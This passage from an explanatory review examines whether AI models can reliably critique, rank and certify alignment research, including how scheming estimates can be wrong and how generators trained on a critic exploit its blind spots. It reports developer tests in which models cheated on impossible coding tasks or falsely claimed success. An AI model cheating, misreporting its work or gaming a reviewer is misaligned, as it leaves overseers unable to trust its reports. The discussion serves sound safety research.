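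Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and wants to use that automated work to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether model critics help those readers catch them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. These are good tests, but a method that works on questions with known answers may still fail on open questions.

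Models were fairly good at rating conceptual arguments in LMCA but close to chance on the alignment research proposals in TASTE, many of which were for experiments. These results seem to contradict Carlsmith's expectation, but nobody had run the experiments when the judges read the proposals, so choosing between them was also conceptual work by Carlsmith's definition. A single project can involve both kinds of evaluation. Choosing the experiment and deciding what its result implies about a more capable model are conceptual, while checking its statistics is not.

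### Misleading safety research without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what could go wrong even if no model is trying to sabotage the research. In its scenario, each generation of models helps assess whether the next one is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers use the resulting estimated probability of scheming to decide whether to deploy the new model.

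That estimate may contain errors that nobody notices. Developers can't safely give a powerful system a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. People may systematically misjudge what the results mean for the powerful system. If developers train models on human approval, the models learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss.

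Some of these errors may be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the system under test that it is being tested. They also cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Such failures are fairly easy to catch by checking whether the code works, but an overconfident interpretation of an experiment is much harder to detect.

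The estimate can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. To see how much this could matter, suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone studies it. Each study always finds a safe model safe, but also finds a scheming model safe half the time. If the ten studies err independently and all find the model safe, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would find even a scheming model safe. The chance of scheming is then about 9%.

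In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists believed that light waves travel through a medium called the ether until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement, and they acknowledge that human researchers also share biases and miss errors. It is still unclear whether research by models would contain more undetected errors than research by people. The models on the conference review panel did share more of their errors than human reviewers did, which directly supports one part of the argument.

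Leike's rule is to discard any work that people can't rigorously evaluate. This protects them from bad papers but also discards some good ones, and somebody still has to judge what the remaining papers show together. Breaking that judgment into smaller questions helps only partly, because experts may also disagree about some of those, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to a new model.

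### Listing objections

How accurate a model critic has to be depends on how people use its output. Accuracy matters least when the model lists possible objections and a reader checks each one. A wrong objection then wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, and a missed flaw leaves the reader no worse off, as long as they also look for flaws themselves.

A critic has to notice flaws that the reader misses. Suppose a reader finds half of a paper's serious flaws and a critic finds 60%. Together they find 80% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if the critic finds everything the reader does. A somewhat less accurate critic may therefore be more useful if it misses different flaws from the reader.

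Planted errors, authors' ratings and blind comparisons of reviews are the right evidence for judging models as critics of alignment research, and models have done best on these tests. Leike was encouraged by the early finding that a model's critiques helped people find more flaws. A critic doesn't have to report every flaw it can detect, as long as people have another way to find the rest.

The order of the objections also matters, because readers with many AI-written papers to get through may read only the first few objections and miss a decisive one further down. They may also stop looking for flaws themselves, in which case a critic that misses the decisive flaw does harm.

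The good results are less certain to extend to conceptual alignment research, because most of the tests used papers with data and experiments, where a reviewer can point to a missing comparison or a wrong number. LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good critique, not whether it can write one.

### Ranking proposals

A critic that ranks proposals only has to do better than the method it replaces, so even a weak critic helps when that method is close to random choice. But it has to compare proposals for the same question accurately, since those are usually the ones competing. The best evidence of this accuracy comes from predictions of research outcomes, and the next best from the preferences of experts who have discussed the proposals.

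So far, the evidence for general models is weak. In TASTE, models were no better than chance when choosing between proposals for the same question. Models also did little better than guessing on the management pitches that Gong and colleagues used. Specialised training helped with those pitches and with predicting experimental results. Baig and colleagues only showed models examples of the researchers' ratings, which is a much weaker test than training on thousands of them.

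Random errors in a ranking do limited harm if a laboratory funds many projects. A consistent bias does more harm because it affects every project the critic picks, and if many laboratories use the same critic, they will all neglect the same directions. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the important tasks that are hard to supervise. Leike thought that choosing better projects could greatly speed up alignment research, but that it was probably the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment is in doubt.

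A laboratory can limit this risk by choosing some projects at random. With room for 20 projects, it might take the critic's 16 top-ranked projects and draw four at random from the rest. The results of those four would help show what the critic undervalues, though measuring its accuracy would take more than one round. When an experiment takes only minutes or hours, running it is better still.

### Certifying a result as sound

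Certification is more demanding because people will act on a paper without checking it again. Suppose that 20 out of 100 papers have a fatal flaw, and that a critic catches 60% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the sound papers:

| | Fatally flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Passed | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This critic would help experts decide which papers to read first. The 28 papers it flagged include 12 of the 20 with fatal flaws, while 28 papers chosen at random would include about five or six. But a pass is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, because one in nine of the passed papers is fatally flawed. If a safety case relies on five passed papers, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 45% chance that at least one is fatally flawed.

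A second critic of the same accuracy helps if its errors are independent of the first critic's. About three flawed papers and 51 sound ones would then pass both critics, so 6% of the papers that pass would be flawed instead of 11%. But at least one critic would flag 29 of the 80 sound papers. A second critic that makes the same errors as the first adds nothing. For the same reason, the critic should differ from the model that wrote the paper.

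The assurance also depends on how many papers are flawed to begin with. If 50 of the 100 papers were fatally flawed, a third of those that passed would be flawed. If a critic was tested on careful human work, its approval could therefore be much less reassuring for work from a generator that makes more mistakes.

Tests on real errors are the most relevant evidence. The best detection rate on withdrawn papers was 26% by the looser standard. If the critic caught only that share of the fatal flaws and raised as many false alarms as before, 19% of the papers it passed would be flawed, barely fewer than the original 20%. If it caught 96%, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with planted errors in older medical papers, only about 1% would be flawed. The detection rate for alignment papers could be anywhere in this range, and for conceptual ones it is probably towards the lower end.

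All these figures assume that authors don't respond to the critic. Suppose instead that authors revise all 28 flagged papers until they pass. The 16 sound papers need only clearer wording. Authors correct the flaw in three of the 12 flawed papers, and in the other nine they rewrite the passage so that the critic no longer flags it. All 100 papers then pass, and 17 of them are fatally flawed. The critic has led authors to correct three papers, but its approval no longer distinguishes sound papers from flawed ones.

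Certification would be safer if it required evidence instead of relying on the critic's impression. Leike gives the example of a program that works only if a certain number is prime. The model that wrote it may have a reliable intuition that the number is prime, but if it offers no evidence, a critic can point this out and people can reject the program. Under this rule, people would also reject correct work when its author can't explain why it is correct. This is a small problem for formal proofs, because a computer can check the evidence. In conceptual research, people would have to reject a great deal or accept weaker evidence.

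### Supplying a training signal

A critic needs to be most reliable when developers train a generator on its verdicts, because the generator can learn to exploit even rare mistakes.

The same 100 papers can illustrate this. Suppose the critic never notices the flaw in one of the 20 flawed papers, but catches 12 of the other 19. It still catches 60% of the flaws overall and still flags 20% of sound papers. After each round, developers retrain the generator so that it produces each type of paper in proportion to how many of that type passed:

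| Rounds of training | Papers the critic passes | Papers with a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 82% | 10% |
| 15 | 85% | 26% |
| 20 | 90% | 52% |

Training works well at first, because sound papers pass twice as often as flawed ones. But papers with the undetectable flaw always pass, while sound papers pass only 80% of the time, so in the long run the undetectable flaw becomes more common. The critic's approval rate rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Reducing false alarms would help as much as catching more flaws. If the critic passed every sound paper, papers with the undetectable flaw would have no advantage, and their share would stay at about 1%.

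This supports Leike's view that an imperfect measure can be useful for a while, as long as developers stop training on it in time. To know when to stop, they need a second measure that they don't train on. If experts thoroughly examined 20 of the papers the critic had passed after 15 rounds, they would find about six with fatal flaws. Once developers also trained on the experts' verdicts, the generator could start to exploit the experts' blind spots.

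The relevant evidence therefore comes from studies that train on one measure and check the results with another. Chen and colleagues tested their agents on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over. But Anthropic notes that such evaluations only approximate real-world misalignment, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive training on other tasks. The evidence for critics of written arguments is weaker. Other models favorably rated the ideas from the generator trained with a judge of citation potential, but nobody carried those ideas out.

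Developers could avoid some of this pressure by training models to imitate good human research instead of rewarding them for a critic's approval. Imitation training doesn't reward a model for fooling the critic, though the model will copy the mistakes in its examples. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether imitation can produce work at the level of a top researcher, and alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from.

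Expert checks also help only if the experts can recognise flaws that the critic misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test of this, in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with the help of models. The errors that the second team misses would show which flaws people and their model critics both overlook.
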